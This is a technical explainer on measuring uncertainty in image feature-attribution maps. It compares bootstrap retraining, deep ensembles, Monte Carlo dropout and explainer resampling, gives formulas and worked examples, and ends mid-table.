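# Bootstrap, ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout error bars for feature attributions on images

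## What an error bar on an attribution measures

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "golf ball" or "parachute". Feature attribution divides one of those scores among the parts of the input to show which parts mattered. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines the problem this way for any model and any kind of feature. For an image, the result is an attribution map, a grid with one number per pixel or patch, usually displayed as a heatmap. The method that computes the map is called the explainer. An error bar on the map is a second grid of the same size that shows how much each number might have differed. The hard part is specifying what would have varied to make the numbers different.

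Error bars are useful because retraining a network can greatly change its attribution map for the same image. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained dozens of copies of one network, ResNet18, on Imagenette, a set of small pictures from ten classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the training pictures. Their accuracy was similar, with 30 of them scoring between 87.4 and 89.1 percent. Yet for a photograph of a golf ball, two copies gave maps whose highlighted areas hardly overlapped, and both maps looked quite unlike the average over 50 copies. This pair was hand-picked as a bad case, but a reader who saw only one of the maps could not have known that the other was possible.

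### The networks and the explainers

ResNet18 is a convolutional network, so its layers slide small filters across the picture. Each layer outputs a stack of grids, called feature maps, that show where each filter responded. The grids get coarser in deeper layers. ReLU units between the filters pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and mixes information among all of them through layers of attention.

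The simplest explainer is the input gradient. If $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on picture $x$, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

that is, how much a tiny change in each pixel would move the score. Such maps look speckled. The example in *SmoothGrad* (2017), for a picture of a gazelle, matches the regions a person would pick out only roughly. The SmoothGrad remedy is to add random noise to the picture many times, compute a map for each noisy copy and average the maps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual noise level as 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

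A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal, because the class score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline picture $x'$, usually plain black, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real picture:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

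Guided backpropagation computes a modified gradient. At each ReLU, it passes a value back only if the value is positive and the unit was active in the forward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, according to fixed local rules, until all of it is assigned to the pixels. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of one convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. The result is smooth but coarse. For a 128 × 128 image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 produces only a 4 × 4 grid.

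LIME and SHAP can treat the network as a black box. LIME makes many altered versions of the picture, for instance with some regions blanked out, records the network's score on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, with the features as players. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, out of $p$ features in all, then feature $i$ gets its average contribution on joining the others:

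$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Computing exact Shapley values involves all $2^p$ coalitions of $p$ features and is NP-hard in general (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). An image of 196 patches has around $10^{59}$ coalitions, so practical SHAP software approximates the values, usually by sampling. It also has to replace the absent features, commonly with values from a set of background examples. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove features and how they estimate the values. Two people who report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

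### Four sources of variation

An attribution map can be written as a function, $R = E(x;\theta,\xi)$, where $x$ is the picture, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\xi$ the random numbers that the explainer draws. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) starts from a general explanation function of this kind, and the review *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024) sorts methods by whether the input, the model or the explainer varies. The model's weights in turn come from a training run, $\theta = T(\theta_0, D)$, which turns starting weights $\theta_0$ and a data set $D$ into final weights. The map therefore has four sources of variation, $x$, $\xi$, $\theta_0$ and $D$, and the random order of the data during training adds to the variation in the weights.

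**Explainer sampling noise** comes from $\xi$, with the network and the image fixed. It can change which features rank highest. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two SHAP runs on the same credit model and the same rejected applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. That data had 16 columns, and an image has far more features to sample over. The input gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LRP draw no random numbers in their standard forms, so they have no such noise.

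**Training randomness** comes from the starting weights and the order of the data. The two golf-ball maps differ for this reason alone.

**The sample of training data** is $D$. A different thousand photographs from the same camera would have produced a somewhat different network. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that a model trained on random data is itself a random variable, and that most interpretation methods ignore this and give a single estimate.

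**Noise in the input** $x$ can change the attribution map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out that gradients in ReLU networks can jump between two pictures that look identical to a person and fall in the same class. *Uncertainty in XAI* gives an example in which randomly masking more and more pixels in a photograph of a wild bee produced 150 altered versions, each with its own map. The maps varied a great deal. But the masking continued until three quarters of the picture was gone, far more than a camera sensor would alter, so much of that spread reflects the network's response to what had become different pictures.

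The three methods that supply most error bars for attributions each touch only part of this list.

| Method | What changes between members | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap with retraining | The training data; usually also starting weights and data order | The picture |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and data order | The training data, the picture |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units of one trained network are switched off | The training data, the training run, the picture |

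Here, a "member" is one of the $K$ networks, or one of the $K$ dropout samples of a single network, whose attribution maps are compared. If the explainer draws random numbers, its sampling noise affects the error bars from all three methods unless someone fixes the seed. None of the methods accounts for noise in the input.

Monte Carlo dropout fits the list worst, because it involves no retraining or new data. It randomly switches off units in the network and uses the resulting variation as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the right weights that remains because the data are limited. The procedure doesn't guarantee that this variation is even roughly the right size, so that has to be checked empirically.

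Explanation uncertainty is easily confused with uncertainty attribution. Explanation uncertainty is how far an attribution may vary. An uncertainty attribution scores the pixels by how much they contribute to the network's uncertainty about its prediction. For the golf ball, an uncertainty attribution might mark the white curve that makes the network uncertain whether the image shows a golf ball or a parachute, while explanation uncertainty would be how much the map for "golf ball" varies. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) explicitly distinguish the two in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*. The survey by Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026), *Concerning Uncertainty*, covers both under the name "uncertainty-aware explainable AI", so a paper with that label may contain no error bars on attributions.

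### The explanation distribution and its summaries

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the explanation distribution, which underlies all these error bars. It is the distribution of attribution maps obtained by keeping the image and the explainer fixed, drawing networks from a chosen probability distribution $q$, and explaining each network's output. A deep ensemble has no formula for $q$, but the definition still works because $q$ is the distribution of final weights produced by repeating the training with fresh random numbers. In the paper's experiments, the five ensemble members differ only in the seed that sets the starting weights and shuffles the data.

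The explanation distribution depends on $q$, so the same image and explainer have one distribution under retraining on new data, another under new starting weights and a third under dropout. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) give a small example of draws from one such $q$, outside imaging, in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*. They drew three networks from a Gaussian distribution around one set of trained weights (the Laplace approximation) and gave each a voltage signal that both flickered and sagged. All three classified the signal correctly and had similar overall accuracy, but their maps differed in whether they attributed the classification to the flicker, the sag or both.

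If the explainer is random too, the variance of the score at pixel $i$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R_i \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{between networks}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R_i \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer sampling noise}}.$$

Estimating the two parts separately requires running the explainer several times on each network. Chen, Yu and colleagues run LIME once per network, which, as they acknowledge, gives only the total. The split can matter for what to do next, because drawing more samples inside LIME or SHAP shrinks only the explainer's part. Hwang and colleagues compared the sources by varying the training seed with the explainer fixed, then the explainer's seed with the model fixed. They found that the model was generally the larger source of disagreement on tables of under a thousand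 rows, while the explainer was the larger source on tables of about 45,000 rows. Hwang and colleagues did not test images, where the balance may well be different.

With maps $R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(K)}$ from $K$ members, the usual summaries are the mean map, the SD map and the coefficient of variation, each computed pixel by pixel:

$$\bar R_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_i^{(k)}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R_i^{(k)}-\bar R_i\big)^2}, \qquad CV_i = \frac{s_i}{\bar R_i}.$$

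Some authors, including Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$, which makes the SD map about 11 percent smaller when $K = 5$. The SD map treats each pixel separately, so it omits the covariance between pixels, which is their tendency to rise and fall together.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro propose combining an explanation and its uncertainty into one image using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with high values marking pixels whose importance is in doubt. However, the coefficient also grows in magnitude as the mean approaches zero, even if the members disagree by the same amount. Suppose three ensemble members give a pixel the scores −0.09, 0.01 and 0.11. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the coefficient is 10. Adding 0.99 to each score leaves the standard deviation at 0.10 but reduces the coefficient to 0.1. Subtracting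 0.02 from each of the original scores changes the coefficient to −10, and subtracting 0.01 makes it undefined because the mean is zero. In a photograph where most pixels are background with mean scores near zero, a raw map of the coefficient can therefore be brightest in the background.

Chen, Yu and colleagues address this by dividing by $|\bar R_i| + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. The value of 10 drops to 0.91 with $\kappa = 0.1$ and to 5 with $\kappa = 0.01$, so the result depends heavily on the choice of constant. Taking absolute values of the scores before averaging also lowers the index. The three scores become 0.09, 0.01 and 0.11, and the coefficient of variation falls to about 0.76, but the index no longer reflects the members' disagreement over whether the pixel counts for or against the class.

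For a whole map, Woerl and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the norm of the mean map divided by the norm of the SD map:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \bar R\rVert_2}{\lVert s\rVert_2}.$$

For input gradients of ResNet18 on Imagenette it averaged about 0.59. The noise was 70 percent larger than the signal.

The mean map is the average of the ensemble members' explanations, which in general differs from the explanation of their averaged output. The two are the same for the gradient of a class score, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. They differ for Grad-CAM and LIME, which contain nonlinear steps. If a deployed ensemble averages its members' predictions, the mean Grad-CAM map is therefore not the Grad-CAM map of the deployed system.

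### Spread and standard error

The SD map describes how far individual members lie from one another. The standard error describes how precisely $K$ members pin down their mean:

$$SE_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

For the scores 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the standard error is about 0.06. With a hundred members of the same kind, the standard deviation would still be about 0.10, but the standard error would be 0.01. Training more networks keeps reducing the standard error but not the standard deviation, which is a property of the training procedure.

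Woerl and colleagues average maps across networks to reduce noise. Averaging 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30, which would take their 0.59 to a little over 3 and make the average map fairly clean. The individual networks remain as erratic as before, so a clinic that runs one of them still gets a map with a ratio of 0.59. If a caption reads "mean ± error, 30 networks" without naming the kind of error, readers can't tell whether it is the standard deviation across networks or the standard error of the mean, which is about 5.5 times smaller.

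The square-root rule also assumes that the ensemble members are independent. Networks trained on resamples of one data set share much of their data, and according to *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), the ordinary variance formula then gives too low a value.

### This network, or the data

People use attribution maps for two purposes, and an error bar that is right for one can be irrelevant to the other.

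Some people use attributions to learn how a particular deployed network works. An auditor who suspects that a classifier recognises a disease by the hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan cares about that classifier, with its actual weights. Others want to know what in the data predicts the label. Woerl and colleagues, for example, want to train a network to predict the course of a tumour from tissue images, then use attribution to find out which visible features predict it. Any other equally accurate network would serve this purpose as well.

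Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) faced the same choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* when deciding how SHAP should treat absent features that correlate with present ones. They concluded that the choice depends on the application, with credit scoring and biological discovery as contrasting examples. The software package described in *xplainfi* (2026) separates a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the "learner", the whole training procedure, which it estimates by training a new model on each resampled data set. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* makes the same distinction. These last two papers concern importance across a whole data set, but the distinction also applies to a single image.

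For the question about the data, disagreement among retrained networks is direct evidence. If 30 equally accurate networks attribute "golf ball" to different parts of the picture, the training data do not determine which part a network has to use, and a discovery based on one map partly reflects that network's starting weights. The spread among the maps measures only some of this risk. Woerl and colleagues hold the data set fixed, so their error bars leave out how the maps would change with another sample of pictures. They also caution that averaging over starting weights does not remove limits common to all the networks, such as the architecture. A deep ensemble's error bars are therefore likely to be too narrow for claims about the world beyond the data set.

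When the question is about one deployed network, the weights are known, so an explainer without random draws gives the same map for a given picture every time. The other 29 networks are different functions, and each of the 30 maps could be a perfectly accurate account of its own network. Woerl and colleagues say that variability does not show that the attributions are wrong. They suggest that an explainer that tracks its network closely may vary more, because it captures more of the lasting effects of the starting weights. An explainer that did not use the weights and only traced the edges in the picture would have an SD map of zero, so small error bars from retraining do not show that a map is faithful to its network.

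Retraining helps the auditor only indirectly. If the stamp in the corner is highlighted in all 30 maps, the problem probably lies in the data or the design, and retraining will not fix it. If it is highlighted in only two, the next version of the product may well not have the problem. This is useful to someone who retrains the system every month. Of the four sources, only explainer sampling noise bears directly on the current network and image, and deterministic explainers have no such noise.

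Monte Carlo dropout does not solve this problem, even though it works on the deployed network itself. Like other sampling methods, it measures the spread around the average prediction of the sampled networks, and that average generally differs from what the original network predicts with all its units switched on. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*. They needed error bars for the boxes that a driving system draws around objects, without altering a detector that had already passed its safety tuning.

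The mean attribution under dropout can differ from the attribution of the deployed network. Suppose two hidden units have the values $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1.2$, and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. In the deployed network, the output and its gradient with respect to $h_1$ are both zero. Dropout with rate one half, with the standard doubling of surviving units, gives four equally likely cases. If only $h_1$ survives, the output and the gradient are both 2. In the other three cases they are zero, so both average 0.5. A mean map from dropout would therefore credit whatever part of the image feeds $h_1$, although a small change there has no effect on the deployed network's output. Drawing the dropout spread around the deployed network's own map does not fix this, because the spread is measured around the dropout mean.

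## Resampling: bootstrap intervals for attributions

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron proposed in 1979, is the standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular sample of data behind it. It treats the available data set as a stand-in for the population and draws new data sets from it. Each new data set contains $n$ items picked at random, with replacement, from the $n$ originals, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The analyst repeats the whole calculation on each new data set. If the items are independent, the spread of the results estimates how much the result would have varied with fresh data.

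There are three places in an attribution where something can be resampled, and the resulting error bars measure different things.

| What to resample | What stays fixed | What the error bar captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's training images | The picture | The sample of training data, plus training randomness if each copy gets a new seed | Noise in the picture |
| The training images of a separate explanation model | The network, the picture | Errors of the explanation model | How the network itself might have differed; noise in the picture |
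| The explainer's altered pictures or reference inputs | The network, the picture | Explainer sampling noise | How the network itself might have differed; noise in the picture |

### Resampling the training images

For a classifier trained on $n$ images, the bootstrap draws $n$ of them with replacement, trains a new network from scratch on the draw, and computes the new network's attribution map for the picture and class of interest. The class has to stay the same even if the new network predicts a different one, since otherwise the maps explain different outputs. After $K$ repetitions, each pixel has $K$ scores. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95 percent interval, and their standard deviation is the pixel's value in the SD map.

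This standard deviation should not be divided by $\sqrt{K}$. Every resample is as large as the original data set, so the spread across resamples already estimates the standard error of a map from one network trained on $n$ images. Percentiles are safer than the standard deviation when many scores cluster at one value. *RoSHAP* (2026), which builds distributions of SHAP values from repeated bootstrap runs, models each value as a mixture of an exact zero and a continuous part, to allow for features that are inactive in some runs.

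The trouble with resampling for neural networks is the repeats. An image escapes one pick with probability $1 - 1/n$, so it escapes all $n$ picks with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.368.$$

A resample therefore contains, on average, about 63.2 percent of the distinct images. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, that is about 31,600 images, and repeats fill the other 18,400 places.

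Repeated images in a resample do no harm to an average or a regression line, because an image that appears twice counts double and the calculation behaves much as it would on $n$ fresh draws. But a large network that already fits an image almost perfectly learns little from a second copy, so it effectively trains on a smaller data set. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) argues that resampling can hurt networks because each resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and trains every network on all the data instead. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports that on eight regression data sets, ensembles trained on resamples always had larger errors than ensembles trained on the full data, by 3 percent to more than 30 percent. According to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian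 Deep Ensembles* (2024), a resampled ensemble may even do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

A weaker network can also have a different attribution map. Suppose that a network trained on the full data set learns to recognise golf balls by their dimples, while one trained on over a third fewer distinct pictures relies on the green of the grass. The resampled maps and the interval around them then highlight grass, although networks trained on $n$ fresh photographs would have highlighted dimples. Drawing more resamples does not remove this bias in the interval's position, but comparing the mean bootstrap map with the mean map of several networks trained on the full data would reveal it.

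The width can be wrong too, and not necessarily in the direction one would guess. Consider a calculation that ignores copies and simply averages over the distinct images in each resample. If it uses a fraction $f$ of the $n$ images, its variance is

$$\frac{1-f}{f}$$

times the variance of an average over $n$ fresh draws. With $f = 0.632$ the factor is 0.58, so the standard deviation comes out about 24 percent too small, because the subsets overlap so much. A network is not an average, and having less data may make it more erratic, so the net effect on a map has to be measured.

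The same factor complicates studies that train on random subsets without repeats. It equals 1 when each subset holds half the data, but only 0.25 when each holds 80 percent. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues trained ensembles on subsets of tabular data such as census records. For most features, the variance of the attributions settled once the subsets held more than half of the data. Some of that settling may occur simply because larger subsets become nearly identical, so differences in the data contribute less variance. They also changed the starting weights along with the subset, so their variances combine the two effects.

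Some authors resample for reasons other than computing intervals. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) describes retraining a model ten times and averaging the importance scores to get a better ranking of features. Each copy is trained on a sample 80 percent the size of the training set, drawn with replacement, which leaves it with about 55 percent of the distinct examples.

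For images, *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) avoids overlap between training sets by splitting CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) each in half. It trains a network on each half and measures the average distance between the two networks' maps. The drawback is that each network has only half the data. More SmoothGrad-style smoothing consistently brought the two maps closer together but moved them further from the unsmoothed originals. A narrower error bar on a smoothed map therefore partly reflects a change in what the map shows.

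Another version of the bootstrap keeps every image and varies only how much each one counts. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, multiply each image's loss by a random positive weight. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they sum to one. Their large-sample theory covers both versions of the bootstrap, and they expect the weighted one to suit deep networks better.

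### New data against new seeds

A network trained on a resample usually also gets a new seed, so separating the effect of the data from that of the seed requires a two-way design, with several seeds for each resample. Attributions from networks that share a resample differ because of training randomness, while the averages for each resample differ mainly because of the data.

Jain and Bates used this design for predictions. Their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, which is zero when all the networks agree. Training randomness was the larger part in every case:

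| Data set | Networks | Data part as a multiple of the seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, 10 resamples × 10 seeds | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18, 4 resamples × 4 seeds | 0.50 |
| ISIC skin lesions (900 training images) | Small network on top of a pretrained ResNet50, 10 × 10 | 0.55 |
| AG News (text) | Pretrained TinyBERT, fine-tuned, 10 × 10 | 0.42 |

These ratios probably overstate the role of the data. An average over four seeds still contains a quarter of the seed variance, and a plain calculation attributes that remainder to the data. In a simple variance model, this adds about 0.25 to the ImageNet ratio, half its value, and about 0.10 to each of the others. The experiment could also understate the effect of a new set of photographs, because a network that fits every training image almost perfectly may respond little to the random weights.

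Predictions can agree while attributions differ, so the split may not carry over to maps, though one small comparison of attributions points the same way. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient attributions to select features from molecular measurements on 13 coral samples. The selected sets overlapped more when only the training samples changed than when only the seed changed. The paper concludes that the starting weights mainly determine the ranking and that the feature lists cannot serve as biomarkers. But each training set left out a single sample, so any two shared 11 of their 12 samples, a much smaller change than a bootstrap resample makes. Even so, the overlap with the seed held fixed was only 0.13 to 0.30 on an index that equals 1 for identical sets.

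Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, compared resampled ensembles with ensembles whose networks differ only in their seeds. The resampled ensembles had no advantage, even after an adjustment for the share of distinct images, so the images that resampling leaves out are not the whole explanation. This is a good reason not to use the bootstrap to improve predictions, but a weaker reason not to use it for error bars, because varying only the seeds does not measure how an attribution map depends on the sample of training images.

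The label "bootstrap interval" sometimes refers to a different procedure, which keeps the trained networks fixed and resamples the test images used to average an evaluation score. This interval leaves out variation between training runs, so a large test set cannot make up for having few trained networks. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) shows how misleading the interval can be. It compares attribution methods on a gaze-estimation task and measures the differences in degrees. In one setting, the 95 percent interval across training seeds was about ±0.58°, compared with about ±0.10° for the interval from resampled test images. In another, with three seeds, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the test across seeds was far from significant. After two more training seeds, neither showed a difference.

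### Resampling the data behind an explanation model

Retrained classifiers give only indirect evidence about the classifier already in use. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) leave that classifier unchanged and train a second network, the explanation model, to predict how important each image region is to the classifier's output. They then apply the bootstrap to the explanation model.

1. Run the classifier on each of $N$ labelled training images and record its loss $\varepsilon_X$, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
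2. Mask each of the $p$ regions in turn, with zeros or with the average value over the data set, and record the new loss $\varepsilon_{X\setminus\{i\}}$. Steps 1 and 2 take $N(p+1)$ runs of the classifier.
3. Convert the increases in loss into shares that sum to one:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{X\setminus\{i\}}-\varepsilon_X}{\sum_j \big(\varepsilon_{X\setminus\{j\}}-\varepsilon_X\big)}.$$

4. Draw $N$ of the labelled images with replacement.
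5. Train an explanation model on the draw until it converges. It receives an image and outputs predicted shares $\hat a_i$, and training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, between $\omega$ and $\hat a$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are $M$ explanation models.
7. Run all $M$ models on a new picture. The median of the $M$ scores for a region is its attribution. The $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles are the ends of its interval, and the distance between them is the uncertainty $u_i$.

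Suppose the loss is 0.1 for a whole picture and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 when each of three regions is masked in turn. The increases are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the regions' shares of the total increase are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If masking a region lowers the loss, its share becomes negative and the shares no longer form a distribution.

The interval accounts for the explanation model's errors from training on a limited set of images and from randomness in that training. It doesn't account for errors that all $M$ models share. If masking with black hardly changes a dark region, every explanation model learns that the region is unimportant, and the interval is narrow around a misleading score. Schwab and Karlen also point out that anyone who has the correct label can compute $\omega$ for a new image directly. The interval therefore describes uncertainty in estimating a quantity that the classifier's outputs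 determine exactly.

They tested whether wide intervals go with wrong scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their classifier, a ResNet-20, told eights from threes with 99.85 percent accuracy. They masked parts of each picture, measured how far the classifier's log-odds changed, and ranked the parts by that change. A part's rank error is the difference between this rank and its rank according to the explanation models. They then correlated rank errors with the widths of 90 percent intervals over 100 unseen test images, using only the top 2.5 percent of pixels by true effect. Ensembles of five explanation models gave significantly higher correlations than random uncertainty values ($p < 0.001$), and ensembles of 100 did significantly better than those of five ($p < 0.001$).

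So the widths do carry information about errors, but the test is narrow. Schwab and Karlen plot the correlations without stating them as numbers, and a small $p$-value doesn't mean a strong correlation. The explanation models worked on a 14 × 14 grid, where 2.5 percent is about five regions, so the correlation for a single picture may rest on very few distinct values. Their experiment on telling gorillas from zebras in larger ImageNet photographs tested the scores but not the intervals. The correlation would also be unchanged if every interval were ten times narrower, so the test can't establish that a 90 percent interval contains the right value 90 percent of the time.

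### Resampling the explainer's own draws

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) derives an interval for explainer sampling noise in the version of SHAP that fills in absent features from background examples, called references. Software for this version normally averages the model's output over all the references for each set of present features, then computes the Shapley values from those averages. This gives one number per feature, with no indication of how much it depended on the choice of references.

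Merrick and Taly reverse the order. For a single reference $r$, they define the value of a feature set $S$ as

$$v_{x,r}(S) = f\big(z(x,r,S)\big) - f(r),$$

where $z(x,r,S)$ takes the features in $S$ from the input $x$ and the rest from $r$. They compute the Shapley values $\phi_i(x,r)$ for that reference alone, then average over references. Shapley values are linear in $v$, so the average equals the usual SHAP value. But now there are $N$ separate numbers for each feature, one per reference, with a mean $\bar\phi_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$. The standard error of that mean gives a 95 percent interval:

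$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A bootstrap that treats the explainer as a black box has to draw a new set of references and repeat the entire Shapley computation for each resample. Merrick and Taly prefer the formula because it needs only the $N$ values from the first run. Most of the reduction in computation comes from keeping those values, since a bootstrap can also resample and re-average them without running the model again. For large $N$, its standard error is practically the same as the formula's. With LIME, one can similarly resample the altered images together with their recorded scores and refit the linear model.

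For images, even the Shapley values for a single reference have to be approximated, usually by adding the patches in random orders and averaging the change in output that each patch causes. If the orders are drawn independently for each reference and the approximation is right on average, the same formula covers the noise from sampling both references and orders.

Their example is a tree-based model of hourly bicycle rentals with five features. With 100 references, the interval ran from −36 to 15 rentals for the hour of the day and from −1 to 12 for whether it was a working day, so neither feature's sign was certain. With the full test set as references, the intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. The model hadn't changed, so only the SHAP calculation became more precise. The hour matters more than its small value suggests, because its positive and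 negative attributions nearly cancelled. Ignoring signs, it had the largest attribution for over 60 percent of the references.

### Replacing retraining with a calculation

For simple enough models, a calculation can also replace resampling the training data. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, use Shapley values to divide up the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Bootstrapping those values means repeating a computation that doubles with each added variable for every resample. They instead derive the values' approximate normal distribution in large samples, which gives intervals directly. In simulations, this took less computation than the bootstrap and could give better intervals. The derivation depends on the explained variance being a smooth function of the correlations in the data, and a convolutional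 network has no such formula.

Tree models fall somewhere in between. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, keep a tree's splits fixed and ask how far its SHAP values could move if a few more training examples arrived with unknown labels. A leaf with $N$ training examples, $n$ of them in the target class, predicts $n/N$. After $m$ unlabelled additions, the prediction could lie anywhere from

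$$\frac{n}{N+m} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{n+m}{N+m}.$$

A leaf with 20 positives out of 60 could predict anything between 20/61 and 21/61 after one addition. With the splits fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so its extremes are easy to compute for any placement of the additions. A step-by-step search finds the placement that moves the value furthest.

Zhu and colleagues checked these intervals against bootstrap retraining on four tabular data sets with 8 to 79 columns. They retrained each model on 100 resamples of the training set and recorded, for every test case and feature, the range from the smallest to the largest SHAP value. Within each case they then compared the ranking of features by this range with the ranking by interval width, allowing two added examples. The average Spearman correlations, where 1 means identical rankings, were:

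| Data set | Single tree | Random forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The lower figures for single trees make sense, because retraining can change a tree's splits, which the intervals treat as fixed. Averaging over 100 trees probably dampens such changes. As with CXPlain, agreement in rank doesn't show whether the intervals are the right size. Some of the agreement may also come from the size of the attributions, since a feature with a large SHAP value has more room to vary under either method.

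## Ensembles: attributions from separately trained networks

In every experiment by Jain and Bates, new seeds changed a network's predictions more than reweighted training data did. A deep ensemble relies on the seeds alone. Getting error bars for an attribution map from one takes four steps:

1. Train $K$ networks of one design on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and its own order of training pictures.
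2. Choose one picture and one class, and keep both the same for all $K$ networks.
3. Run the same explainer, with the same settings, on each network's score for that class.
4. Compute the mean map and the SD map pixel by pixel.

The score in step 3 should be the raw class score $S_c$, not the probability $p_c$ that the network's final softmax step makes out of the scores. Woerl and colleagues derive the gradient of the probability,

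$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\Big),$$

which shrinks to zero as $p_c$ approaches 0 or 1. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to $p_c(1-p_c)$. If two networks have identical score gradients but one is 90 percent sure and the other 99.9 percent sure, their probability maps differ in strength by a factor of 90, and the SD map mostly records the difference in confidence. Raw scores have a milder version of the problem. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves its predicted classes unchanged but doubles its gradient map. Dividing each map by its own norm before step 4 removes such differences.

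Members also differ in anything else the training code draws at random, such as which units dropout switches off during training. They share the same data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Woerl and colleagues would ideally average over architectures too, since the choice of architecture has nothing to do with the phenomenon in the pictures, but they didn't because nobody knows what a suitable general set of architectures would be.

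### Thirty networks per design

Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks of each of three convolutional designs: ResNet18, its much deeper relative ResNet101, and VGG19, a plain stack of 19 layers. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette at 128 × 128 pixels. They then measured the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of eight kinds of map and averaged it over pictures held back from training:

| Explainer | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | Imagenette, VGG19 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
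|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
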